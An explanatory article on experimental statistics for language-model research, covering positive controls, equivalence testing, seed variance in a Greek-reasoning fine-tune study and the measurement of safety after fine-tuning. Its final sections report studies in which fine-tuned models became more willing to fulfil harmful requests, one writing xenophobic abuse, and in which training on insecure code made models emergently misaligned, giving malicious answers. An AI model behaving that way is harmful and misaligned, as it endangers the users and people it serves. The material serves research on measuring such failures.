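A team that plans its experiment around a minimum detectable effect has to estimate the noise first, and pilot studies are often too small to do this well. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), which also involves no training, projected from five items that a sample of 12 could detect a difference of 0.065 on one of its measures. The seven added items varied more than the first five, and the minimum detectable difference turned out to be 0.133. Even with all 25 available items, it was 0.071. A noise estimate based on only five values could easily be this far off.

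*Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, applies the same reasoning to training. It considers extending the study to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model with 300 to 400 problems. The comparison counts changes and would need 249 of them, but the extension would produce only 60 to 90 per arm. The paper concludes that a null result from this experiment would be uninformative and that a positive result would be unreliable.

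### Reading a result against its control

In the earlier example, five baselines had a mean of 62.0 and a 95% band of ±3.9 points for one new run. If the trained model scores 63.0, its one-point gain is well inside the band and is compatible with true effects from about −2.9 to +4.9 points. The minimum detectable effect of this design is about 5.2 points if the true standard deviation is 1.27. It is larger than 3.9 because a model with a true effect of exactly 3.9 points would score outside the band only about half the time.

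Suppose the team has also trained one positive control, and it scores 15 points above the baseline mean, so the evaluation clearly responds to this treatment. The control scores 14 points above the intervention, whereas two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 5.0 points only about one time in twenty. The team can say that the intervention did much less than the control, and that an effect above 4.9 points is unlikely.

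A control at +4.5 is much less useful, even though it falls outside the band. The 95% interval for its effect runs from +0.6 to +8.4. If the true effect is 4.5 points, a second control run would land inside the band about one time in three. The control is also only 3.5 points above the intervention, which is within the 5.0 points expected from chance, so the team can't even show that the intervention did less than the control.

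If the control scores only +2, the experiment has failed in the clinical sense. The interval from −2.9 to +4.9 still describes the change in the score, but the score may not reflect the ability the team cares about, because a treatment known to improve that ability made no detectable difference.

| Positive control | Intervention inside the band (+1) | Intervention outside the band (+6) |
|---|---|---|
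| Moved strongly (+15) | Informative null: effects above 4.9 points are unlikely, and smaller ones remain possible | Evidence of an effect, smaller than the control's |
| Moved barely (+4.5) | Weak null: the intervention may have done as much as the control | Evidence of an effect, but the ranking of intervention and control is unclear |
| Did not move (+2) | Failed experiment: no conclusion about the underlying ability | Evidence of an effect on the score, and a reason to find out what went wrong with the control |
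| Not run | A limit on the change in score only, unless earlier work shows that the evaluation responds | Evidence of an effect on the score |

The control matters much less in the right-hand column because, as the FDA text notes, a trial that finds a difference between two treatments has shown that it could detect one. The usual cautions about false alarms and the general effects of further training still apply.

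Many studies belong in the bottom row. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), which studies prompt formats and involves no training, is unusually open about this. It ruled out two technical faults that might have produced its null result but ran no positive control, so it says the null does not show that the experiment was sensitive enough to detect an effect.

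Past experiments can sometimes stand in for a missing control. E10 allows this when similar trials have regularly detected effective drugs and the new trial closely follows their design and conduct. For a language model, the earlier experiment should have used the same test, the same prompts, a similar model and a similar amount of training. A test that detected an improvement in a large model may not detect one in a small model that scores at chance level.

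### What makes a control weak

A positive control may be weak because its treatment has a small effect. A team that trains only one control model can miss this if results vary widely between seeds. Suppose three seeds of a control gain 12, 5 and 1 points. A team that ran only the first would think it had a strong control. The average gain is 6 points, but its 95% interval extends nearly 14 points on each side, even before allowing for noise in the baseline, so the three runs don't show that the treatment works on average.

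Lack of headroom is another cause. If the baseline already scores 97 out of 100, no control can add more than three points. In one of Panthi and Abdelfattah's experiments, agents completed 25 of 32 tasks with the warnings and 25 without them. In 23 cases both agents succeeded despite the faulty tool, so the warnings had little room to help. A test with a baseline of 97 still has plenty of room to show harm, and a control that lowers the score would reveal whether the test can detect it. The control should therefore push the score in the direction of the effect the team is looking for.

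A control is also weak if the model never learned from it. The learning rate may have been too low, or a data-loading error may have dropped the control's examples. E10 lists a similar problem in drug trials, where patients who don't take their pills make an effective drug look useless. A team can check by asking the control model about its training material, separately from the main evaluation. If the model hasn't learned the material, the evaluation had nothing to detect. Zhang and Yao ran a similar check when they edited recordings to change particular acoustic properties. One edit didn't produce the intended change, so they reported it as a failed manipulation rather than a null effect.

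The intervention also needs this check. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered the stored memories of robot-control systems to see whether the robots used the facts in them. On one task, the altered memories reached every decision in only 70 to 83% of trials, so a small effect could be partly due to incomplete delivery. Luo and colleagues limit their conclusion to the changes "as delivered".

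Some controls have a large effect only on tests that closely resemble their training data. For example, a model trained on worked solutions to one kind of algebra problem may gain 15 points on similar problems and nothing on a general mathematics exam. The gain shows that the algebra test can detect an effect of training, but not that the exam can, so it can't support a null result on the exam. Training on the test questions is the extreme case, since a model can memorise the answers without any gain in skill. A team that reports null results on ten tests should report the control's result on each one.

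A control may have the opposite of its intended effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studies features that sparse autoencoders find inside already trained language models, so its intervention doesn't involve training. The researchers associated each feature with a word, removed the feature from the model's internal activity, and tested whether this harmed the prediction of that word more than the prediction of others. It did for 45% of the features. The remaining features might have been mislabeled, or the test might have missed their effects.

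To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers removed directions in the model's activity that they had calculated should strongly affect the chosen word. In both arms that used a 160-million-parameter model, the control worked as intended, and the test detected 79% and 100% of the directions. In the two arms that used a 410-million-parameter model, 19% and 93% of the removals harmed the chosen word less than other words, the reverse of what they intended. They excluded those two arms when judging the test's sensitivity.

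Discarding arms with broken controls was sensible, but the resulting sensitivity figure of 90% is probably too high. The rule for discarding arms uses the same score as the measure of detection, so it tends to keep arms with high detection. Across all four arms, the test detected about 61% of the directions. In the arm with the worst control, the test still supported 42% of the real features, against 2% of comparison features, so it evidently could respond there and the fault was mainly in the control. The positive findings in that arm still count, but the control doesn't help interpret the features that failed.

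The criterion for passing a control can also be wrong. Zhang and Yao first looked for the brain's response to a sound within 300 milliseconds of its start, and the control failed. The response in their data peaked at 452 milliseconds. If they had kept the first criterion, they would have thrown away a usable dataset. A team that changes its criterion after a failure should report the change, as they did, because otherwise the team can keep adjusting the control until it passes.

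An unusually weak result from a familiar positive control is worth investigating even if the control passes. Suppose a control dataset raised the score by about 12 points in several earlier experiments but by only 5 in the new one. The evaluation detected an effect, but some fault may be shrinking every effect in the experiment, including the intervention's.

### When the control is much stronger than the intervention

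A positive control can also be too strong. If it adds 15 points and the team expects its intervention to add two, the control shows only that the evaluation can detect large effects. For example, Luo and colleagues showed that blocking a robot's view after a visual cue reduced its success rate from 94.0% to 73.5%. They accept that this does not show that their test could detect the small effects of changing a fact in the robot's memory.

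A similar problem arises in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), which tests whether language models' explanations draw on the real causes of their answers. The study involves no training. A sentence that attributed a wrong answer to an expert made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. Eftekharizadeh chose this cue because it was the strongest of several, so that a weak manipulation could not explain a later null result. But the cue could affect the explanations far less than it affects the answers. A failed test therefore supports only the conclusion "not established", and does not show that the cue has no effect on the explanations.

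Regulators addressed this objection in studies of whether a drug lengthens the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical recovery between beats. An increase of about 5 milliseconds is enough to concern them. ICH guidance approved in 2008 requires the positive control to produce a statistically significant increase and the study to be able to detect an increase of about 5 milliseconds. If the control's effect is much larger, researchers can examine it away from its peak, when it has fallen close to 5 milliseconds, or use a drug whose usual effect is about that size.

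A training team can do something similar by varying the dose of its control. It might train one model on all the control data, another on a tenth of it and a third on a hundredth, with neutral data making up the difference. If the full dose adds 15 points and the tenth adds 5, the evaluation has responded to an effect close to the size the team wants to rule out. The effect won't necessarily shrink in proportion to the data, so the team has to measure each dose, and the weaker doses need more seeds.

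When training many control models is too expensive, a simulation can still show how large an effect the analysis can detect. Zhang and Yao used artificial links of different strengths, and the number of observations needed rose from 314 for a correlation of 0.40 to 4,888 for one of 0.10. A training team could add artificial gains of one, two and five points to its baseline scores and count how often its analysis finds them. This would test only the statistics, not whether the test questions respond to what the model has learned.

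The control should also match the intervention in kind. If the intervention trains a model on essays meant to make it more honest, a control that teaches trivia through question-and-answer pairs is a poor match, even if its effect is the right size. Essays written to make the model less honest would be closer, provided earlier work had shown that they have that effect. They should be similar in length to the intervention's essays and used at the same stage of training, and the same tests should be run on both models.

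### Equivalence tests and bounds

An ordinary significance test can't establish that an intervention had no effect. As Luo and colleagues write, "Nonsignificance alone is not equivalence." The test checks whether the data are compatible with an effect of zero, and data from a sufficiently noisy experiment are compatible with an effect of almost any size.

Equivalence testing requires evidence that an effect is too small to matter, rather than assuming so until the data show otherwise. Before seeing the results, the team chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter in either direction. It then runs two tests, one to rule out effects at or below the negative margin and one to rule out effects at or above the positive margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the team can claim that the effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval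 lies entirely between the negative and positive margins. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

In the example, the 90% interval for the intervention at +1 runs from −2.0 to +4.0 points. If the team had chosen a margin of ±3 points, the interval would extend beyond it and so would not establish equivalence, even though the ordinary test found no effect. If five intervention runs averaged +1, the interval would narrow to about −0.7 to +2.7, and the team could claim equivalence.

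With the single run, a margin of ±5 points would also have let the team claim equivalence. The team must therefore fix the margin in advance, because otherwise it could call almost any null "equivalent" by choosing a margin just wider than the interval. The margin should depend on how the result will be used. A developer might ignore a two-point loss on a trivia test but delay a release over a two-point rise in harmful answers. For trials that compare a new drug with an established one, E10 also limits the margin to the smallest benefit that the established drug would reliably have over a placebo, because a wider margin could let through a drug no better than a placebo.

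Luo and colleagues registered a margin of ±7.5 points for a comparison in which they changed facts in a robot's memory. They note that even a successful test would not exclude smaller effects. In another experiment, access to memory raised the success rate from 69.5% to 73.5%. This gain was statistically significant, but its upper limit was 7.7 points, below the 10 points they had set in advance as the criterion for a meaningful benefit. The gain was probably real but too small to meet that criterion. Reporting only "significant" or "not significant" would have omitted one of these facts.

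A team with no agreed margin can still report a bound. It can write that the score changed by +1 point, with a 95% interval from −2.9 to +4.9, and that the positive control changed it by 15, rather than writing that "the training had no effect". Readers can then apply their own margins. Zhang and Yao reported a bound on the patterns that listeners shared. They estimated how consistently each brain measure varied with the excerpt across listeners. The strongest of 156 measures scored 0.09, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The most consistent of the listeners' ratings scored 0.22. Zhang and Yao concluded that any shared pattern in the brain recordings was less than half as strong as the one in the ratings, which is more informative than saying that they found none.

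A measured effect of exactly zero is no more trustworthy than any other null result. Eftekharizadeh points out that under greedy decoding, a change inside the model can shift the probabilities of many tokens without changing which one is most likely at any step. The output text is then identical, so the measured effect is zero. The same thing can happen on a multiple-choice test when training makes a model less confident in its answers without changing any of them. A measure based on the probabilities could detect the shift.

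Noise makes equivalence harder to show because it widens the interval, but equivalence testing cannot reveal whether the evaluation would respond to a real change. According to the FDA text, researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to prevent errors that make treatments look alike. A training team that wants to show its new data is harmless has the same incentive problem. If the data never reaches the model, or the test is too easy to reveal damage, the scores will barely move and the interval may fit inside the margin. Studies of the QT interval therefore guard against both noise and an unresponsive test. According to *The thorough QT/QTc study 4 years after the implementation of the ICH E14 guidance* (Darpo, 2010), they normally include a positive control as well as a placebo, and have enough statistical power to exclude an effect above 10 milliseconds.

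## A Greek-language fine-tune whose score moved 7.7 points with the random seed

In August 2026, Ayoub Kirouane and Christos Petrocheilos of Sophea AI in Athens published *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a study of training language models to reason in Greek. The models write out their reasoning, called a trace, and then answer. Before training, they answered Greek questions well, but none of 1,000 traces was mainly in Greek, so a Greek reader could not easily check the reasoning.

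Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned one model from Alibaba's Qwen family, one from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small add-on sets of weights. All four models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The models have 21 to 36 billion parameters but use about four billion for any one token, which reduces the computation needed to run them.

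Half of the 118,092 training examples had reasoning traces. Their questions came mostly from public English datasets. For most of the questions, a commercial model wrote a new solution in Greek, which was kept only if its final answer was correct. The other half were ordinary instructions and conversations without traces, mostly in Greek.

The main accuracy test had 1,000 Greek questions on mathematics, commonsense and logic, and the score was the average across the three subjects. The Qwen model scored 77.2 before fine-tuning, and the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5. For several weeks, Kirouane and Petrocheilos attributed the drop to the data and built five more versions of the corpus to fix it.

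### One configuration, three seeds

They then trained one Qwen configuration three times on the reasoning examples, changing only the seed. The seed determined the initial LoRA weights and the order of the examples.

| Seed | Score | Logic | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores spanned 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The models answered with greedy decoding, so evaluation noise was probably negligible. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos later regenerated one model's answers to a longer test, all 5,156 matched the originals. The usual margin of error for a 1,000-question test, ±3.4 points by their calculation, doesn't include variation between seeds because it covers only the choice of questions.

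Every difference the researchers had been interpreting was smaller than 7.7 points, including those they had attributed to better data or a changed training schedule. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written up.

They also ran a control on their method of selecting data. They had scored each trace for signs of actual reasoning, such as backtracking and checking, and kept the 15,607 highest-scoring examples. Before running the control, they predicted that these examples would beat a random sample of the same size by more than two points. Training on the selected examples gave a score of 69.5, and training on the random ones gave 69.0. Training on the whole pool of 62,562 also gave 69.5.

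### The difference that held up across 15 runs

One finding about the training recipe held up. Models trained only on the examples with traces (reasoning-only) scored higher than models that then continued training on a mix that included the conversational half (two-phase). In a single comparison, the difference was 6.3 points, which was also less than the range between seeds. But the project had by then produced six reasoning-only models and nine two-phase models. They averaged 73.6 and 66.7, a difference of 6.9 points, and the reasoning-only model scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings.

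Averaging makes this 6.9-point difference credible, even though single runs can vary by more, because high and low runs partly cancel. If the standard deviation between runs is 4.4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 4.4 × √2, or 6.2 points, so a gap of 6.9 is barely more than one standard error. For averages of six and nine runs, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 × √(1/6 + 1/9), or 2.3 points, so the same gap is three standard errors.

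Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a permutation test, which doesn't require estimating the standard deviation or assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. It measures how often randomly dividing the 15 scores into groups of six and nine would produce a gap at least this large. There are 5,005 such divisions, and the p-value of 0.0008 corresponds to about four of them.

The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests, for several reasons:

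- The 15 models were left over from earlier experiments, and the version of the corpus varied within both groups. When the test shuffled only models trained on the same version, just 16 arrangements were possible. The real one ranked second, giving p = 0.125, and the lowest value this test could have produced was 0.0625.
- Some of the logic questions had leaked into the training data. Without them, the gap was 5.3 points and p was 0.0164.
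- Nearly every other configuration had only one seed. Many of the 15 models therefore probably started from the same seed, and their scores may be less independent than the test assumes.
- The two-phase models trained for longer, and no sham-trained control separates the effect of extra training from that of the conversational data.

Part of the gap may also come from how the models presented their answers rather than how well they reasoned. Two-phase models left out the requested final answer line on 33 to 40% of questions, compared with 2 to 12% for the reasoning-only models, excluding the extra seed runs.

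Replication can't correct a fault that affects every run in the same way. All twelve fine-tuned models scored below the base model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points, but when Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for only the letter of the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points above it. This is one of six measurement faults they list, separate from the five conclusions that the seed test overturned.

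The recipes ranked in the opposite order for gpt-oss, where reasoning-only scored 62.5 and two-phase scored 68.1. Each score comes from one run, so the reversal is no better established than the single Qwen comparison was.

### What a difference inside the band means

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the 7.7-point range as their noise band, but it is too narrow to serve as a threshold for a real effect. If the true standard deviation is 4.4 points, two runs of an unchanged recipe will differ by more than 7.7 points about 22% of the time. For the difference to exceed the threshold only 5% of the time, the threshold must be 1.96 × √2 × 4.4, or about 12 points. That calculation treats 4.4 as exact, but it is an estimate from three runs. Replacing 1.96 with the t factor for three runs raises the threshold to about 27 points.

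A comparison this insensitive also can't show that an effect is zero. The study's section on data selection is headed "Data selection does nothing", but the measured gain of 0.5 points is compatible with true effects from about −12 to +13 points, even if the standard deviation is known. The predicted two-point gain fits the result almost as well as no gain does. The study reports the difference as 0.31 standard errors, but that standard error appears to include only the variation from sampling questions. The experiment gives no reason to use the selection method, but it doesn't rule out that the method helps.

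The same problem affects the study's first result, that fine-tuning changed accuracy very little. The released Qwen model scored 73.7 on the longer test, against 80.6 for its base. Kirouane and Petrocheilos decline to interpret this 6.9-point loss because it is smaller than the 7.7-point change between seeds. That is sensible for a single run, but the rest of their data suggest the loss is real. All four released models scored below their bases in all three subjects. On the shorter test, the nine two-phase models averaged more than ten points below the base, and the six reasoning-only models averaged nearly four points below it.

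Much of that loss may come from the missing answer lines. Counting only responses that included the line reduces the released Qwen model's deficit from 9.6 points to 0.2 in mathematics and from 6.6 to 4.0 in commonsense. These smaller gaps are only a rough guide, because the two models left out the line on different questions.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per arm to detect a 6.3-point effect with 90% probability, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect. They did not have the resources for either. At the more usual 80% probability, the numbers are about 8 and 30.

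These numbers depend on the square of a standard deviation estimated from only three runs, and its 95% interval is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. At the lower end, three seeds per arm would be enough to detect the 6.3-point effect, and at the upper end it would take about 400.

### An occasional failed run

The interval also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, and they may not. Two of the three runs scored almost the same, and the third scored far lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that this looks more like a training recipe that sometimes fails than ordinary random variation.

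Logic fell by about 20 points in the lower-scoring run, and because it makes up a third of the average, it accounts for six or seven of the points lost. The logic task is to label statements true, false or unknown. In one of the study's examples, a change of seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it had started answering "unknown" instead. A shift like this could produce a large drop in the score with little change in reasoning ability. Since most of the drop came from logic, the mathematics and commonsense scores may be much less noisy than the average, so separate noise bands for the three subjects would have been more useful.

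Other fine-tuning studies have found failed runs mixed in with normal ones. In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026) trained a small Qwen model to choose the right software function for a request, partly by imitating a larger model. One recipe scored 81.1, 82.0, 48.7, 31.5 and 62.2% on five seeds, and another scored 86.5, 83.8 and 0.9% on three. In the 0.9% run, the model wrote its reasoning and then stopped before naming a function. In *GRAIN* (2026), Mistral models fine-tuned on medical questions scored from about 10% in failed runs to nearly 70% in successful ones.

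For recipes like these, a mean and standard deviation describe neither the normal runs nor the failures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) instead separates the probability that a run succeeds from the scores of the successful runs. Three runs are too few for this, because one failure in three is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to correct its mistakes on web pages. On the hardest task, success rates clustered near 9% and 80%, and a run had roughly a 30% chance of failing. They needed ten runs to see this pattern, and even ten left some doubt. A statistical test for two clusters gave p = 0.38 with five runs and 0.07 with ten.

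Their results also suggest that a band made by changing only the seed can be too narrow for comparing datasets. On that task, the particular batch of training data accounted for 48% of the variance, while the seed accounted for at most 10%. The Greek study's three runs used the same corpus, but many of its comparisons were between different corpora.

With enough seeds, a team can check whether a few failed runs explain a gap between two recipes. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, in a safety classifier trained on 15 seeds. Three of its comparisons showed a gap, and 76 to 95% of each gap remained without the highest and lowest fifths of the runs, so most of it came from typical runs.

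Reusing the 4.4-point figure elsewhere would be a mistake. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wonder whether mixture-of-experts models are unusually sensitive to the seed, since the starting weights could affect which sub-networks get trained. But *Routing by Analogy* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.3 to 1.9 points for OLMoE, another mixture-of-experts model. In the Greek study, the nine two-phase models all scored between 64.4 and 69.9, so their standard deviation can't be more than 2.9, even though they were trained on different corpora. Either the failure is rare or it mainly affects the reasoning-only recipe.

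### Measures that barely moved

Two other measures were stable across the same three seeds. The typical trace was always entirely in Greek script, and it was 132, 148 or 152 words long, depending on the seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos base most of their remaining conclusions on measures like these.

The language probably stayed stable across seeds because nearly every reasoning example had a Greek trace, so the model learned the same habit each time. By contrast, a correct answer to a logic question can depend on a small difference in probability between "true" and "unknown", which a small change in the weights could reverse.

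As they point out, the language measure was also at its ceiling. It can't go above 100%, so it would have varied little even if the seeds had differed in how firmly they established the habit. This doesn't undermine the main finding, because the share of traces in Greek rose from zero to about 98%, but the measure can't rank recipes that all reach the ceiling.

Trace length could have risen or fallen, so it is better evidence of stability. Its standard deviation was about 11 words. Even with the wide multiplier that three runs require, the band for a new run extends only from about 91 to 197 words, far below the untrained model's typical trace of 1,010 words.

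Not every measure of behaviour was stable across the seeds. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, so a team has to check each measure separately.

### Reinforcement learning with a random reward

The final stage of the study was an attempt to fix the missing answer lines. It started from a Qwen model that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had fine-tuned on matched Greek and English examples, so that it reasoned in the language of the question. This model left out the answer line on 24.1% of Greek questions and leaked the answer into its reasoning trace on 3.5%. When told to reason in English about a Greek question, it did so 44.8% of the time.

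They trained four versions with reinforcement learning, using the same 2,000 prompts, seed and number of steps. A program gave the first version rewards for a correct answer, the requested format and finishing within the length limit. The second also earned rewards for reasoning in the right language, and the third for obeying instructions about which language to use. The fourth received random rewards.

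The random-reward version is a form of sham-trained control, which goes through the same training but with rewards that carry no information about which answers are good. This control is particularly important for Qwen models. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that random rewards raised an earlier Qwen model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Some researchers attribute such gains to mechanisms within reinforcement learning, and others to test questions that had leaked into the model's earlier training data. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that neither explanation is complete. Whatever the cause, a higher score after reinforcement learning does not show that such a model learned from the reward.

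Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore decided in advance to withdraw any result that the random-reward model matched. They also set targets of under 10% for missing lines and at most 1.5% for leaks. They would call obedience trainable only if it rose by at least 15 points, to 60% or more.

| Model | Missing final line | Answer leaked into trace | Obeys "reason in English" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
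| Before reinforcement learning | 24.1% | 3.53% | 44.8% | 73.7 |
| Random reward | 22.1% | 3.61% | 44.1% | 74.0 |
| Correctness, format and finishing | 2.5% | 0.00% | 48.8% | 77.2 |
| With language reward | 5.6% | 0.04% | 45.9% | 77.2 |
| With obedience reward | 2.8% | 0.02% | 53.9% | 77.0 |

The random-reward model barely changed, which is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on these prompts would have fixed the format. All three models with a format reward improved by a similar amount, so the result doesn't rest on a single successful run, although the three did share a seed.

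The evidence on obedience is weaker. The 9.1-point rise missed the target, and the first model gained 4.0 points without any reward for obedience. That leaves about five points to attribute to the extra reward, and each arm was run only once.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos make no claim about the accuracy gain of roughly 3.5 points because it falls inside the 7.7-point band. But that band comes from repeating the fine-tuning, and all four models here started from the same fine-tuned model. The noise from reinforcement learning could be much smaller, and the three models with informative rewards finished within 0.2 points of each other. The gain may well be real, perhaps because more answers now had the requested final line. Repeating the reinforcement learning with new seeds would give the right band for testing it.

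Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran their random-reward control only once, and the effect of random rewards can vary widely from one seed to the next. Mao and colleagues gave random rewards to eight copies of a partly trained OLMo-2 model that scored 13.5% on arithmetic problems, and four of them ended between 59.0 and 77.5%. A team that had trained only one copy could easily have concluded that random rewards do nothing. Kirouane and Petrocheilos write that their control rules out elicitation, meaning that training brought out abilities the model already had. One flat run can't establish that for every measure. Finding out how often this model improves without an informative reward would take several more random-reward runs, at about 78 GPU-hours each.

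## Safety scores before and after fine-tuning

The Greek study scored its models on a thousand questions with known answers. Testing whether fine-tuning has made a model less safe is usually harder, because the harmful behaviour may appear in only a few answers per hundred, the model samples its answers at random, and another language model decides which of them count as harmful. The tests can also be very short. In *Position*, a critique of research on humanlike misbehaviour in models, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point to many studies that use about 50 questions and some that use fewer than ten.

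### How a rate of 2 in 100 behaves

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, and a team tests it on 100 prompts with one answer each. If the answers are independent and the model doesn't change, the number of harmful answers will vary from test to test as follows.

| Harmful answers in 100 | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 5 or more | 5% |

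If the team runs the test twice, there is a 64% chance that one score will be at least double the other (counting any score above zero as double a score of zero). A rise from 2% to 4% after fine-tuning is therefore very weak evidence on a test this size. A score of zero isn't reassuring either, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

For the usual 5% threshold and 80% chance of detection, the number of prompts needed to detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ is roughly:

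prompts per model ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 prompts per model. Detecting a doubling from 20% to 40% takes about 80, and detecting one from 0.2% to 0.4% takes about 11,700.

Collecting 150 answers to each of eight prompts is no substitute for testing 1,140 different prompts, because the result would describe only those eight prompts. Even a test with 1,140 different prompts would not measure training noise.

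### The 150-checkpoint study

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had planned to study ways of protecting safety during fine-tuning, but first had to find out whether they could measure safety repeatably. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public sets of ordinary instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Each set had 14,624 examples, with safety-related questions removed. They trained each model on each set with five seeds for five epochs (passes through the data) and saved a checkpoint after each epoch, which gave 100 checkpoints. A control experiment supplied the other 50.

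The safety test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a safe model should refuse. A Mistral model trained as a grader labels whether each answer fulfils the request, and the harmfulness score is the share of answers that do.

The widest spread between seeds came from Llama after four epochs on Dolly, where harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Sampling of answers probably explains only part of this. With 440 prompts, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five tests would typically span less than 5 points. A nine-point range across five runs suggests a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, and the 95% band for a sixth run would extend about 12 points on either side of the mean. If a protective method cut harmfulness by 10 points in one run, the result would fall inside that band. Most of the study's other bands would be narrower.

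Fraser and colleagues also tested individual models five times each at a temperature of 0.7. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the base models. When asked to write abuse about Asian students, one fine-tuned model scolded the user in one test and wrote xenophobic abuse in another. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

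Several smaller conclusions depended on the seed or the model:

- **Temperature:** Raising it from 0 to 0.7 always increased Llama's average harmfulness, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team with one fine-tuned model could have concluded the opposite. For Mistral, temperature made no discernible difference.
- **Epochs:** Earlier studies disagreed about whether longer fine-tuning makes a model more or less safe. Here harmfulness rose or stayed level after the first epoch.
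- **Provider:** GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after fine-tuning through OpenAI's interface, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards.

The main conclusion held up much better. In every combination of open model and dataset, fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially above the base model's level. However, Fraser and colleagues call both open models instruction-tuned but link to the versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, part of the rise may come from the models learning to answer requests at all.

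In a control experiment that resembles sham training, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions and then trained it on its own answers, again from five seeds. The resulting models were only slightly more harmful than the base model, and far less harmful than those trained on the human-written Dolly answers or the standard Alpaca answers. The mechanics of fine-tuning therefore can't explain most of the increase in harmfulness. However, a model has little to learn from its own answers, so this control probably changed the weights less than the real training did.

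### When the test or the grader changes the conclusion

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by a team that included three of the same researchers. The team fine-tuned four models and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell, unlike in the earlier study, which used different models and a different grader.

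The choice of prompts could reverse a result. Llama-8B fine-tuned on school mathematics was safer than its base model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another prompt set, BeaverTails-Intent. Grading errors also affected the results. Fine-tuning Qwen-4B on multiple-choice science questions appeared to raise its rate of harmful answers from 27.0% to 48.7%. But models trained on such questions often replied to safety prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of those letters unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking that answers are coherent. Their error bands show the spread across four training settings, not across seeds, so some of the reversals could be training noise.

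Gupta and colleagues isolated the effect of grading by scoring the same answers in several ways. The share of answers rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grader and on whether borderline scores counted. This more than threefold difference is larger than the doubling in the example above, and sampling more answers would not reduce it.

### Emergent misalignment from one seed to the next

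In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They used the term emergent misalignment for broadly bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow bad task. Their list of follow-up ideas, *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, warns that models trained identically except for the seed differ in how misaligned they become, and recommends training at least a couple of models for each set-up.

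Scores also depend on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but 6% on 48 questions that they had preregistered.

Low misalignment rates make failed replications hard to interpret. One commenter on the list of open problems fine-tuned a Gemini model, asked each question five times and saw no misalignment. If there were eight questions, a model with a 5% misalignment rate would have about a 13% chance of giving no misaligned answers in 40 tries. Another commenter got one strikingly malevolent answer from Llama-3.3-70B, then sampled 1,000 more answers to the same prompt and saw none as bad.

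Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, trained a Qwen coding model with LoRA add-ons of 18 sizes, using three seeds for each. Misalignment peaked at intermediate sizes, but the rate was only around 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions. Cundy calls the results noisy.

Schreiber and Goldstein provide the clearest figures by seed. They trained 12 open models separately on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds for nearly all of them, and collected 720 answers from each trained model. A grader scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code model scored than the secure-code one, and an asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

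| Model | First seed | Second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* | 3.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | 1.12 |
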